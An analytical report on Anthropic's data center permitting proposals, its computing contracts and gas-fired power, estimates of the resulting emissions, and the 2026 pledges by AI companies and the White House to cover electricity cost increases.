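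Anthropic also rejected China's approach to building. Chinese regulators typically issue construction permits in three to six months, which Anthropic attributed partly to looser standards and mostly to a political system that rewards officials for rushing favored projects and ignoring environmental rules. It wrote that copying many of these practices would violate core American values. Still, its own targets were closer to China's pace than to the American one, allowing less than a year to choose a site and complete its NEPA review. The main difference from China would be that Americans could still challenge the review in court.

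### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made many similar requests in its October 2025 letter to the White House science office, but its proposals relied more on public money. It wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to the factories' suppliers, makers of grid equipment and AI servers, and AI data centers. It also asked for grants, loans and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials. Like Anthropic, OpenAI mentioned the Defense Production Act, but only the part that allows the government to finance production, while Anthropic was interested in the President's power to give orders.

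OpenAI complained that one Midwest transmission line, Cardinal-Hickory Creek, had taken 13 years to complete. It wanted federal regulators to use their "backstop" authority more often to approve certain lines when a state refuses or fails to act, and it wanted Congress to expand that authority. A backstop normally lets the state decide first, whereas the state would have no jurisdiction under Anthropic's reading of section 1222.

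OpenAI also welcomed an Energy Department proposal for federal regulators to write standard rules for connecting very large electricity users, a matter that states and utilities have mostly handled. OpenAI favored a Texas policy called "connect and manage", which lets a large user connect before the utility finishes upgrading the grid, as long as the user cuts its consumption when power runs short. This could reduce costs for ratepayers because the utility gets more use out of its existing grid.

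OpenAI wanted to give states shorter deadlines for decisions under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, which lets a state block a federally permitted project that would break its water quality rules. It also asked for a standard permitting process for data center campuses with advanced cooling, and uniform rules for their backup generators.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted faster NEPA reviews and more categorical exclusions for projects on federal land, and it supported the SPEED Act, a bill in Congress to reduce delays. But its letter didn't propose using federal land to avoid local zoning, so counties would keep their say over most of the sites it had in mind. OpenAI went further on state AI laws. It suggested that Congress exempt companies from state rules on the safety and security of frontier models if they voluntarily worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal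 office that tests AI models. Anthropic had objected that July to blocking such laws without a national standard.

### What has become policy

Parts of Anthropic's plan quickly became federal policy, though Anthropic can't take much credit. On July 23, 2025, two days after Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, President Trump signed an executive order on data center permits that matched three of Anthropic's recommendations. He told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer federal land for data centers, asked agencies to identify NEPA exclusions that could cover them, and had the Army Corps of Engineers consider a nationwide wetlands permit. President Biden had already ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites for AI data centers that January.

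According to OpenAI's letter, by October 2025 the Energy Department had also created a NEPA exclusion for very small nuclear reactors on federal sites, and the administration had announced plans to revise the rules on when builders can start work under the Clean Air Act. Both steps fit Anthropic's general aim of faster permits but don't follow its specific proposals. The idea that developers should pay for grid costs has also gained support. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reported that by February 2026 the White House was discussing a pledge with large technology companies similar to the one Anthropic had just made.

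Anthropic's *Policy* page, which sets out its priorities as of June 2026, says the rules for permitting new power plants and transmission lines still "need to change" and refers readers to the company's 2025 report for details. It highlights faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear projects and for long-distance power lines. Anthropic neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier ideas about federal land, national security exemptions and compulsory grid connections there.

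Anthropic changed some of its language in 2026. In February, *Covering electricity price increases* promised that the company would pay for higher electricity prices. It said the country would need 50 GW for AI "over the next several years", but did not mention 2028. By June, Anthropic was arguing that every company building AI infrastructure should bear the costs, whereas in 2025 it had only suggested that the government could arrange this for transmission lines. It was also exploring data centers in other democratic countries, although in 2025 it had warned against moving AI infrastructure abroad and letting others lead.

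### Anthropic and the moratorium bills

State and local governments have begun to consider moratoria, or temporary bans, on approving or building data centers. In April 2026 the Maine House of Representatives passed a bill to halt construction of large data centers until November 2027, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). New York senators introduced a bill to pause new permits, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. A bill in Congress (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) would pause AI data center development nationwide, according to Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*.

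Anthropic takes no position on state or national moratoria in its June 2026 policy page, but it's hard to see how the company could support one while asking for faster construction. In February it wrote that the country "needs to build new data centers quickly". By August it was urging its infrastructure partners to build at full speed, according to a CNBC report relayed by 杨 in *Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*.

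Anthropic's 2025 proposals would also make state and local moratoria less effective. Projects on federal land wouldn't need county zoning permits, so a county couldn't block them by refusing to issue permits. Anthropic considered protection from state restrictions a major advantage of federal land. The effect would be small within Maine or New York, which have very little federal land, but developers could respond to a halt there by building on federal sites in the West. Congress could pass a moratorium that covered federal land as well. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recommends that governments use any pause to collect data, make projects more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Anthropic's plan for federal sites would leave much less time for this work.

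## What Anthropic has contracted and how it is powered

Anthropic has secured more computing without waiting for the government to act on its proposals. By October 2026 it had contracted for about 15 GW, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a case study of the company's power use and emissions. The 50 GW estimate from July 2025 included about 10 GW for each leading American developer in 2028. Anthropic has now contracted for about 50% more than that, though some of its sites are abroad.

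Anthropic rents nearly all of this capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and they can finance them because Anthropic has promised years of payments.

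These figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public. The company filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2. The share sale later that month raised around $81 billion, the most in history, according to *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026).

### Who supplies the computing

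Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. All three also invest in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own computing needs first. To depend on them less, Anthropic started a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run data centers dedicated to Anthropic. It also turned to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

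| Supplier | Date | Reported size | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | $50 billion | Data centers in Texas and New York |
| Amazon | By mid-2026 | More than $100 billion | Cloud computing |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Use of SpaceX's Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic Direct partners | From about September 30, 2026 | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Leased computing in dedicated data centers |
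| Suppliers of Google's TPU chips | Disclosed October 2026 | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | More computing, starting between 2028 and 2031 |

These amounts may overlap because Fluidstack also develops and operates data centers for Anthropic, so their sum would be misleading. Anthropic reported a total of about $900.9 billion in committed spending on computing and infrastructure in its amended prospectus, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). About half falls before 2030, and most of the rest extends through 2045. Only $70.7 billion is due in the first year.

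The SpaceX deals gave Anthropic access to Colossus, a data center campus in Memphis, Tennessee, associated with Musk's AI company xAI. SpaceX's share filing put the price at $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At that price, Anthropic would pay $55 billion from May 2026 to the end of 2029, less than half of the $120.5 billion in the prospectus. The later deals must therefore cover much more computing or set a higher price for it.

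In *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all* (2026), Ketan Joshi, a critic of the arrangement, estimated that the first Colossus data center uses about 2.9 TWh of electricity a year, an average draw of about 0.33 GW. A new solar plant next door will produce about 0.05 TWh a year, less than 2% of what the data center uses.

### How much of the 15 GW exists

Most of the 15 GW has been promised but not yet delivered. The Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW to specific sites, which leaves 5.4 to 9.1 GW with no known location. Until those locations are known, neighbors can't object to the data centers and outsiders can't tell what will power them.

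Anthropic has less capacity running than it has contracted. In *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) gives a schedule for running capacity of 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. On that schedule, Anthropic could have up to a third of its contracted capacity running by the end of 2026, and would then have to add about 5 GW in each of the next two years. OpenAI's slow progress with Stargate suggests that it is hard to predict from a signed contract when the computers will start running.

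Anthropic signs contracts early partly because, as it told investors, it has underestimated its computing needs before and customers have consistently wanted more than it had. Under Anthropic Direct, it commits to the building first and chooses most of the chips later, since buildings take longer to prepare than chips but cost less. The first of these data centers began operating in 2026.

### Why developers build their own gas plants

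A developer that can't get enough electricity from the grid in time can build a gas power plant beside the data center. Turbines or large engines burn gas from a pipeline to drive generators, and the electricity goes straight to the computers. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation because the power doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

The main attraction of on-site gas power is speed. Fortune (2026) reported that even data centers with all their approvals wait years for a grid connection. For a developer with customers already waiting, a year's delay can cost far more than expensive electricity. Gas also works at night and in calm weather, so a site needs less storage than it would with solar or wind.

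The quickest equipment to install is often the least efficient. A simple cycle turbine burns gas and releases the hot exhaust, while a combined cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam and drive a second turbine. Better Data Center Project estimates that about 2.5 GW of Anthropic's contracted power will come from on-site gas, and that simple cycle turbines and engines will supply 80% of that 2.5 GW. These machines emit more pollution per unit of electricity than a modern combined cycle plant.

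On-site plants also break down, and a data center without a good grid connection has little backup power. AI computers can change their power use by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains generators. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes cracked turbines at the Colossus campus, where xAI installed batteries to absorb the swings. When an on-site gas plant failed at a Vantage data center in Virginia, the operator ran diesel generators for nearly 24 hours, and residents complained about the noise and air pollution.

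Many developers are turning to on-site gas power. The research firm Cleanview counted 110 GW of these projects in October 2026, up from 20 GW the previous summer, and Better Data Center Project counted 177 GW of planned capacity. Many of these plants may never open. A Bloomberg analysis cited by Fortune found that 99 proposed plants would emit about 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year at normal rates of use, enough to raise emissions from US electricity by about 20%.

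### The $3.4 billion generator purchase

In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, an equipment supplier in San Antonio, for about $3.4 billion. OnePWR had placed the orders with Caterpillar, the manufacturer, and the generators should become available within two years. The Financial Times first reported the deal in November, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), and called it the largest direct investment in power equipment by an AI company.

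Anthropic paid for faster delivery as much as for the generators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts the normal wait at six years. The $3.4 billion price works out to about $2,000 per kilowatt, including help with engineering and construction. Anthropic didn't buy OnePWR or take on its employees.

The identification of Anthropic as the buyer comes from the newspaper's reporting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) notes that OnePWR's financial adviser, Piper Sandler, confirmed a $3.4 billion sale to an AI lab but didn't name the lab or give the capacity. The matching price makes the newspaper's report credible. Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR immediately answered Fortune's questions about it.

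The purchase goes further than Anthropic's 2025 policy report suggested. In that report, Anthropic doubted that a 5 GW site could run entirely on its own power plants by 2028. Running at full output, the new generators could supply about a third of the power for such a site, or less if some were kept in reserve.

### What Anthropic told investors about power and fuel

Anthropic's prospectus has a separate risk section on electricity and fuel, titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so investors can't judge from the section how likely a shortage is. But it contains commitments more specific than anything in Anthropic's policy papers.

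The basic problem is a shortage of power plants and transmission lines, which Anthropic had described to the government. Data center developers are competing for what is available. Transformers, turbines and substations can take years to get, and manufacturers have limited capacity and face higher prices.

Some planned data centers will run on their own gas plants. *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that, for these sites, Anthropic worries less about the supply of gas than about pipelines. Developers tend to gather where state and local rules allow on-site generation, so Anthropic expects "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity", and its own purchases will add to that competition.

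Anthropic will also pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It might accept that because a price spike would do less harm than a pipeline too small to run the plants, which could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. If 2.5 GW of on-site plants ran at 80% of capacity, they would generate about 17.5 TWh a year. Assuming they burn 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, each $1 increase in the price of an MMBtu would cost Anthropic roughly $175 million a year, compared with the $5.6 billion it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

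Some power and data center contracts last 20 years, and some require Anthropic to pay for computing whether or not it uses it, so it would still owe the money if it decided to slow down. Its equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom last only five years. Global Data Center Hub argues that the long terms make new plants possible because lenders want a customer who will pay for decades. A 20-year contract also gives the owner of a gas plant that opens in 2028 a reason to keep it running until 2048. Anthropic also guaranteed up to $500 million of another data center company's contract to buy power.

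These fuel costs are separate from Anthropic's promise to cover increases in consumers' electricity bills.

### The estimate of Anthropic's emissions

Better Data Center Project's study, published on November 16, 2026, estimates how this capacity will affect the climate. The group mapped the US sites it could connect to Anthropic, identified on-site gas plants, and estimated which plants on the grid would produce the rest of the electricity. It concluded that about 87% of Anthropic's power at these sites in 2028 would come from gas and 11% from coal.

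The sites would emit 17 to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. Carbon dioxide equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, weighted by how much they warm the climate. The range reflects uncertainty about how heavily Anthropic will use its computers and how much cooling they will need.

It is possible to reconstruct the middle estimate in three steps:

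1. Running 9.6 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would take 84 TWh.
2. At an average of 80% of full power, the sites would use about 67 TWh.
3. The study puts emissions at 1,033 to 1,076 pounds per megawatt-hour, or about 0.48 metric tons. Multiplying that by 67 million megawatt-hours gives 32 million tons.

The numbers fit at 80% of full power, a figure that has to cover both computer use and cooling. That is higher than the 50% Berkeley Lab assumed for data centers in general, at which the same sites would emit about 20 million tons. AI companies that are short of computing have good reason to run their chips hard, so 80% is plausible for Anthropic, but the top of the study's range would require about 93% of full power all year. The bottom of the range is roughly what 5.9 GW would emit at 70%.

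The estimate leaves out capacity with no known site. The group assumes that all the capacity tied to sites will be running in 2028, so the estimate would be too high if construction ran late.

### Whether to count the average plant or the extra plant

The study's most debatable step is how it assigns grid electricity to Anthropic. Electricity from a wind farm and a coal plant mixes on the same wires, so nobody can trace which plant powered a particular computer. One method assigns every customer the grid's average mix. Better Data Center Project instead estimated which plants would produce more because of Anthropic's data centers.

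Suppose a 500-megawatt data center starts up when the region's nuclear plants are already running at full power and its wind and solar plants are producing all they can. Grid operators will meet the new demand with plants that can increase their output, known as marginal plants, which usually burn gas or coal. The group counts no renewable electricity from the US grid for Anthropic in 2028, because the company hasn't paid for any new renewable plants there.

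This is a sensible way to estimate what Anthropic's demand changes, but the result depends on where and when the power is used. WattTime notes that the same computing load could cause power plants in Wyoming to burn coal at certain times. In a windy region with more power than its lines can carry, extra demand might use wind power that would otherwise be wasted.

The method is also harder to defend over several years. Utilities that expect more data centers build new plants for them, and most new US capacity is solar and wind. If Anthropic's demand leads a utility to build a solar farm it otherwise wouldn't have built, some of that clean power should count in Anthropic's total. But slow permits and grid connections already limit how much solar and wind developers can add, so much of it would probably be built anyway. Gas plants will likely meet most of the new demand by 2028, though giving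 renewables no share probably overstates the emissions somewhat.

Using an average lowers the result by a fifth to a third. The table applies four rates to the same 67 TWh.

| How to count the electricity | Metric tons per megawatt-hour | Emissions in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The study's method | 0.48 | 32 million tons |
| On-site gas at the study's overall rate, the rest at the US average | 0.38 | 26 million tons |
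| The US average for everything | 0.35 | 23 million tons |
| The rate for large US data centers in 2024 and 2025 | 0.31 | 21 million tons |

The second row is the fairest version of the average method, because about a quarter of the power will come from gas plants built for Anthropic, and their emissions are the same however the grid's emissions are divided up. Even 26 million tons may be too low, because inefficient on-site plants emit more than the study's overall rate implies and Anthropic's sites are in regions that rely heavily on coal and gas.

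The last row comes from a Harvard study of 403 of the largest US data centers, which the Associated Press covered in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026). Those data centers used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025 and caused 25.7 million metric tons of emissions. Anthropic's sites would use about four-fifths as much electricity in 2028. Under any of the four methods, Anthropic's emissions would be comparable to the combined emissions of most of the country's biggest data centers just before its expansion began.

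Better Data Center Project wrote that Anthropic's emissions could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. The three companies' most recent totals add up to 32.9 million tons, slightly more than the middle estimate for Anthropic, so the claim is true only in the upper part of the estimate's range. Those totals also use average grid emissions, while the Anthropic estimate uses emissions from marginal plants. Using grid averages, Anthropic would emit perhaps 26 million tons, which is more than any one of the three companies but well below their combined total.

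The group's comparison with California is equally close. The state's power plants emitted 31.1 million tons in 2024, slightly less than the middle estimate for Anthropic's sites but more than the estimate from the average method. The group's comparison with the whole country is better supported, since Anthropic's sites would add 1.1% to 2.5% to emissions from US electricity.

### Anthropic's clean energy record

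As of November 2026, Better Data Center Project had found no direct commitments by Anthropic to renewable energy in the United States, only in Norway and Canada. The Canadian commitment involves a data center campus in Nova Scotia that the energy company EverWind plans to build along with new renewable power plants.

On its infrastructure page, Anthropic says it is "working to broaden our energy mix" with geothermal, wind, solar and newer technologies. That doesn't contradict the study, since a company can work on something for years without signing a contract. But Anthropic has signed contracts for gas. Given the 20-year deals in the prospectus, it is hard to attribute this difference to a lack of money or a reluctance to make long commitments.

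The finding covers only what Anthropic has disclosed and bought directly. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a supplier may have bought clean power for a site that Anthropic uses. Companies disagree about how much credit such purchases should earn. Heatmap reports that Google and Microsoft are on one side and Meta and Amazon on the other in a dispute over the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the voluntary standard that companies use to report emissions. For now, the outcome would change little for Anthropic's own US power purchases, because it has disclosed no clean ones.

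Anthropic comes closest to an explanation in the prospectus, where it warned that clean energy "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require", or might cost more. Cost and quantity are real problems at this scale. The timing argument is weaker because, in Anthropic's 2025 plan for federal sites, new solar plants would be ready months before new gas plants. However, Anthropic assumed faster permits and new transmission lines in that plan, and it has since moved ahead of other buyers in the queue for gas equipment.

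OpenAI's power supply looks much like Anthropic's. Anthropic scored 59 out of 100 and OpenAI 56 on a tracker that rates AI companies on the power their data centers use, according to Changemakr's *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions*. A company would score 100 if it used only grid power from the world's cleanest grids. Amazon scored highest of the eight companies, with 68, and xAI scored 6. OpenAI also depends partly on gas equipment at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where the developer has had trouble with the backup turbines.

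## Promises to pay for higher electricity bills

In early 2026 several of the largest AI companies promised that their data centers would not raise other people's electricity bills. Anthropic, which made its promise on February 11, said it would address two ways that a data center can raise bills: the utility may have to build new equipment that all its customers help pay for, and the extra demand can raise the market price of power.

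### How a data center can raise other people's bills

These examples use invented numbers to show how each effect works. Suppose a utility sells 20 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, and a new 1 GW data center running at 80% of capacity uses another 7 million. The lines and substations that serve the data center cost $50 million a year, and the utility spreads that cost over every MWh it sells. Each MWh then costs $1.85 more. The data center pays $13 million and everyone else pays $37 million. A household that uses 10 MWh a year pays about $19 more a year.

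The data center can also lower bills, because it helps pay for the existing grid. If that grid costs $1 billion a year, customers pay $50 per MWh for it before the data center arrives. Afterwards the utility spreads $1.05 billion over 27 million MWh, or about $39 per MWh, and the household's share falls from $500 a year to $389. Other customers pay more only if the new equipment costs more than $350 million a year, which is more likely when the data center needs new power plants as well as new lines.

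Market prices work differently. In much of the country, a grid operator buys electricity from the cheapest plants first, then pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs. Suppose customers in a region use 10 GW on a hot afternoon, and the region has exactly 10 GW of plants that charge $40 per MWh or less. The next plants charge $60. A data center that adds 1 GW of demand raises the price to $60 for everyone, so the other customers pay $600,000 for that hour instead of $400,000. If this happens for 500 hours a year, they pay an extra $100 million.

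The data center in this example pays its own electricity bill in full, but the other customers still lose $100 million. So a company that promises only to pay for its own power has not promised to protect other customers from higher market prices. Those prices affect customers less at first if their utility owns its power plants or buys power under long contracts.

### Whether data centers have raised bills

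US electricity prices rose 7.1% in 2025, over twice the rate of inflation, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. It adds that several reports point to large AI data centers as the main cause. Companies put more emphasis on other causes. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the increases partly to inflation, supply shortages and overdue grid upgrades. Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers* reported that the strength of the link between data centers and prices was still debated in early 2026.

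The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, whose grid covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is highest. PJM's independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's auction, a much larger case of the market-price effect in the example.

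Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found, however, that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases. Both findings can be true, because a new customer mostly helps to pay for existing capacity when a grid has some to spare, but adds to the need for expensive new supply when there is a shortage, as there now is in PJM. The older data are of little use for predicting what happens when many gigawatt-scale sites connect at once.

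A lower average price also doesn't prove that households pay less. If households pay 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and large users pay 8 cents, adding a large user lowers the average even though nobody's rate has changed.

The consulting firm ICF estimated that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to Boak (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. That would add $22 to $60 to a $150 monthly bill. Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026) notes that lower property taxes sometimes help offset higher energy costs for residents near data centers. But a market like PJM's spreads price increases over a whole region, while the tax revenue goes to the places that host the data centers.

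### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's most definite promise is to pay, through higher monthly electricity charges, for all of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the part that other customers would normally pay. In the first example, Anthropic would pay the full $50 million a year instead of $13 million. State regulators could check this fairly easily for a substation that serves one site, but less easily for a regional line that serves several data centers and a growing city, because people can disagree about who benefits from the line. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a deal between Google and the utility AES Indiana.

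Anthropic was more cautious about power plants. Reuters' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs as data center expansions threaten to raise* (2026) reports that the company said it would "work to" match its data centers' needs with net-new generation, meaning supply that would not exist without its commitment, rather than buy credits or sign contracts for existing capacity. Adding supply makes the promise more useful to other customers. If Anthropic bought the output of an old nuclear plant, the plant's previous customers would need power from elsewhere, and the region would be just as short as before.

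But Anthropic set no deadline, and it didn't say whether the new supply must be in the same region as the data center or produce power during the hours the data center uses it. A solar farm in Texas can generate as much electricity in a year as a data center in Virginia uses, without lowering bills in Virginia.

Anthropic promised that when new plants aren't ready, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand had raised prices, and would cover the increase. In the second example, it would owe the other customers $100 million a year.

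Anthropic also said it was investing in systems that cut its data centers' power use when demand peaks. Small cuts can save a lot of money because utilities must build enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest. If a 1 GW data center cut its use by 300 megawatts for 50 hours a year, it would use about 0.2% less electricity that year. The utility could then avoid building 300 megawatts of power plants, which would cost $600 million at the price per kilowatt Anthropic paid for its own gas generators.

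Anthropic didn't say how much it would cut its power use or who could order the cuts. State legislators from both parties have asked PJM, the grid operator, for a much firmer measure that would let it force new data centers to stop drawing power at peak times. Tech companies have resisted this, according to the AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk*.

### Why price effects are hardest to check

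Anthropic's experts will have to estimate what electricity would have cost if a data center had never opened, and reasonable people can reach very different estimates. Outsiders will find that price harder to check than a utility's bill for a substation or the existence of a power plant.

In the second example, the $100 million depends on the assumption that the price would otherwise have stayed at $40. If an old plant was about to close and that alone would have raised the price to $50, the data center is responsible for only $10 of the increase, and Anthropic owes $50 million. The estimate is harder to make over several years, because high prices encourage investors to build plants that later bring prices down.

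It is also unclear how to divide responsibility for a price increase among several companies. Suppose the region has 11 GW of cheap plants and 10 GW of existing demand. Two companies each open a 1 GW data center, and together they push the price from $40 to $60. Each company could argue that it owes nothing, because its data center alone would have fit within the spare gigawatt. But removing either data center would bring the price back to $40, which suggests that each company owes the full amount. Total payments would be zero under the first method and twice the actual harm under the second. Anthropic hasn't said which method it would use.

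The people who help with the estimate may not be neutral either. A utility usually earns a return on what it builds, so it has a financial reason to please a large new customer. Anthropic didn't promise to publish the estimates or let a regulator review them. It also didn't say how the money would reach people outside the local utility's territory, although a data center in Ohio can raise prices for customers in New Jersey.

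### How much of Anthropic's computing the pledge covers

These commitments apply directly only to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. This distinction matters because Anthropic rents most of its computing.

Anthropic's contracts allow a rough estimate of how much of its capacity the pledge covers directly. Of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure, $125.2 billion (14%) is rent for the dedicated data centers in its Anthropic Direct program. Adding the $50 billion Fluidstack project and up to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips that might go into partners' buildings raises the share to as much as 36%. If every dollar bought the same amount of capacity, the pledge would apply directly to between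 2 and 5.4 GW of the 15 GW that Anthropic has contracted, and the other 9.6 to 13 GW would be leased.

Spending is only a rough measure of capacity. Renting a building costs far less per gigawatt than renting one full of chips, so the pledge could cover more capacity than this estimate implies. Some of the capacity is also outside the United States. Still, the estimate would have to be far off for the pledge to cover most of Anthropic's computing.

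The wording also leaves a gap. If Amazon built a new data center and rented much of it to Anthropic, the site would not be an "existing" data center when Anthropic signed the contract, but Anthropic might not count it as one it had developed with a partner.

Microsoft limited its pledge to data centers that it builds, owns and operates, so residents near sites it leases have to rely on the owner's promises. Amazon, Google and xAI have made promises too, through an agreement with the White House.

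### The order of the promises

President Trump applied pressure before any of these companies announced a pledge. On January 12, 2026, he wrote that big technology companies must "pay their own way". He added that his administration had been talking to Microsoft, which would make "major changes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026).

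Microsoft pledged the next day to ask utilities and state regulators to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. Some people had suggested that the public should help pay because AI will be so beneficial. Microsoft called that "both unfair and politically unrealistic", which suggests politics was part of its reasoning.

OpenAI followed on January 20 with *Stargate Community*, promising to pay its own way on energy so that its Stargate sites wouldn't raise local electricity prices. Each site would have its own plan. That same month, the administration intervened in PJM's market. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the aim was to get new power plants built and make data center companies pay for them.

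The press had already reported on a draft White House agreement by the time Anthropic made its promise in February. Under the draft, as Plautz described it, companies would agree to cover their infrastructure costs, sign long-term power contracts and accept rates that would not raise prices for nearby homes. Trump previewed the final version in his State of the Union address on February 24, according to Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*.

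On March 4, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. TechInformed lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic was not among them. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies would "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need, pay for all new power delivery infrastructure, and negotiate separate rates with utilities and states.

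| | Microsoft, January 13 | OpenAI, January 20 | Anthropic, February 11 | White House pledge, March 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | Pays for the upgrades its growth requires | Funds the upgrades its sites require | Pays 100% of upgrades needed for connection | Signers pay for all new delivery infrastructure |
| New generation | Contracts for power in advance and helps utilities add supply | Funds new supply, depending on the site | Will "work to" match its needs with net-new supply | Signers build, bring or buy new supply |
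| Effect on market prices | General promise not to raise prices | General promise not to raise prices | Estimates and covers the increase where new supply is missing | General promise not to raise household costs |
| Data centers covered | Those it builds, owns and operates | Stargate sites | Those developed with partners | Signers' data centers |

The White House terms are stronger than Anthropic's in one important way, because signers promise to pay for their power and infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity. If a utility is recovering $50 million a year for 20 years and the data center closes after five, the company still owes the remaining $750 million under the White House terms. Anthropic's promise to pay through its monthly charges doesn't settle who pays after those charges stop.

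### Whether one company led the others

Microsoft has a better claim to having started this series of promises than Anthropic, which announced its own after two competitors had. Semafor wrote that Microsoft's commitment had "set the bar" for the industry, and OpenAI welcomed it in its own announcement. But Microsoft had been in talks with the White House beforehand, so it may have been the first to give in to pressure that all the companies faced.

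Some of that pressure came from legislators. When Anthropic announced its pledge, New York senators had introduced their bill to pause new data center permits, and Senator Chris Van Hollen was promoting one that would require AI companies to pay the costs of their expansion, as The Decoder reported. Answering voters with a voluntary promise would cost the companies less than either bill. Trump described the White House pledge as "PR help", according to Boak.

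Political pressure explains the timing of the promises better than imitation does, but it doesn't fully explain their content. Anthropic was the only one of the three to offer a separate payment for its effect on market prices, and the White House terms announced three weeks later didn't include one. Anthropic may have hoped other companies would copy that offer, but they had not done so by March.

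### What has happened since

In July the White House announced many more signers. Boak and Daly (2026), in a later version of Boak's article, reported that the governors of 23 states had joined, along with at least 187 companies. Of those companies, 55 were utilities and 27 developed data centers. Trump predicted that bills would fall because data centers would have electricity left over for the grid.

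The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) claims that the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure measures how much electricity the participants deliver, not how much data centers pay toward the costs they cause.

The pledge remains nonbinding, and the proclamation contains no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that energy experts have doubted the pledge will do much to protect consumers. Most Republican governors signed, while Democratic governors complained that the White House had not contacted them.

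North Carolina's governor and attorney general responded by asking Duke Energy, a utility among the new signers, to turn its promise into enforceable protections. McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*, reported their request on the day Duke joined. Duke was also seeking approval at the time for a rate increase that could reach 18% for customers of one subsidiary.

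State tariffs for large users are more reliable than pledges. A tariff is a set of rates and conditions that regulators approve and a utility can enforce against its customers. More states are adopting special tariffs for very large users. New Jersey legislators sent the governor a bill requiring one for new and existing data centers of at least 50 megawatts (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). Including existing sites matters because New Jersey customers may already be paying for equipment built to serve those sites.

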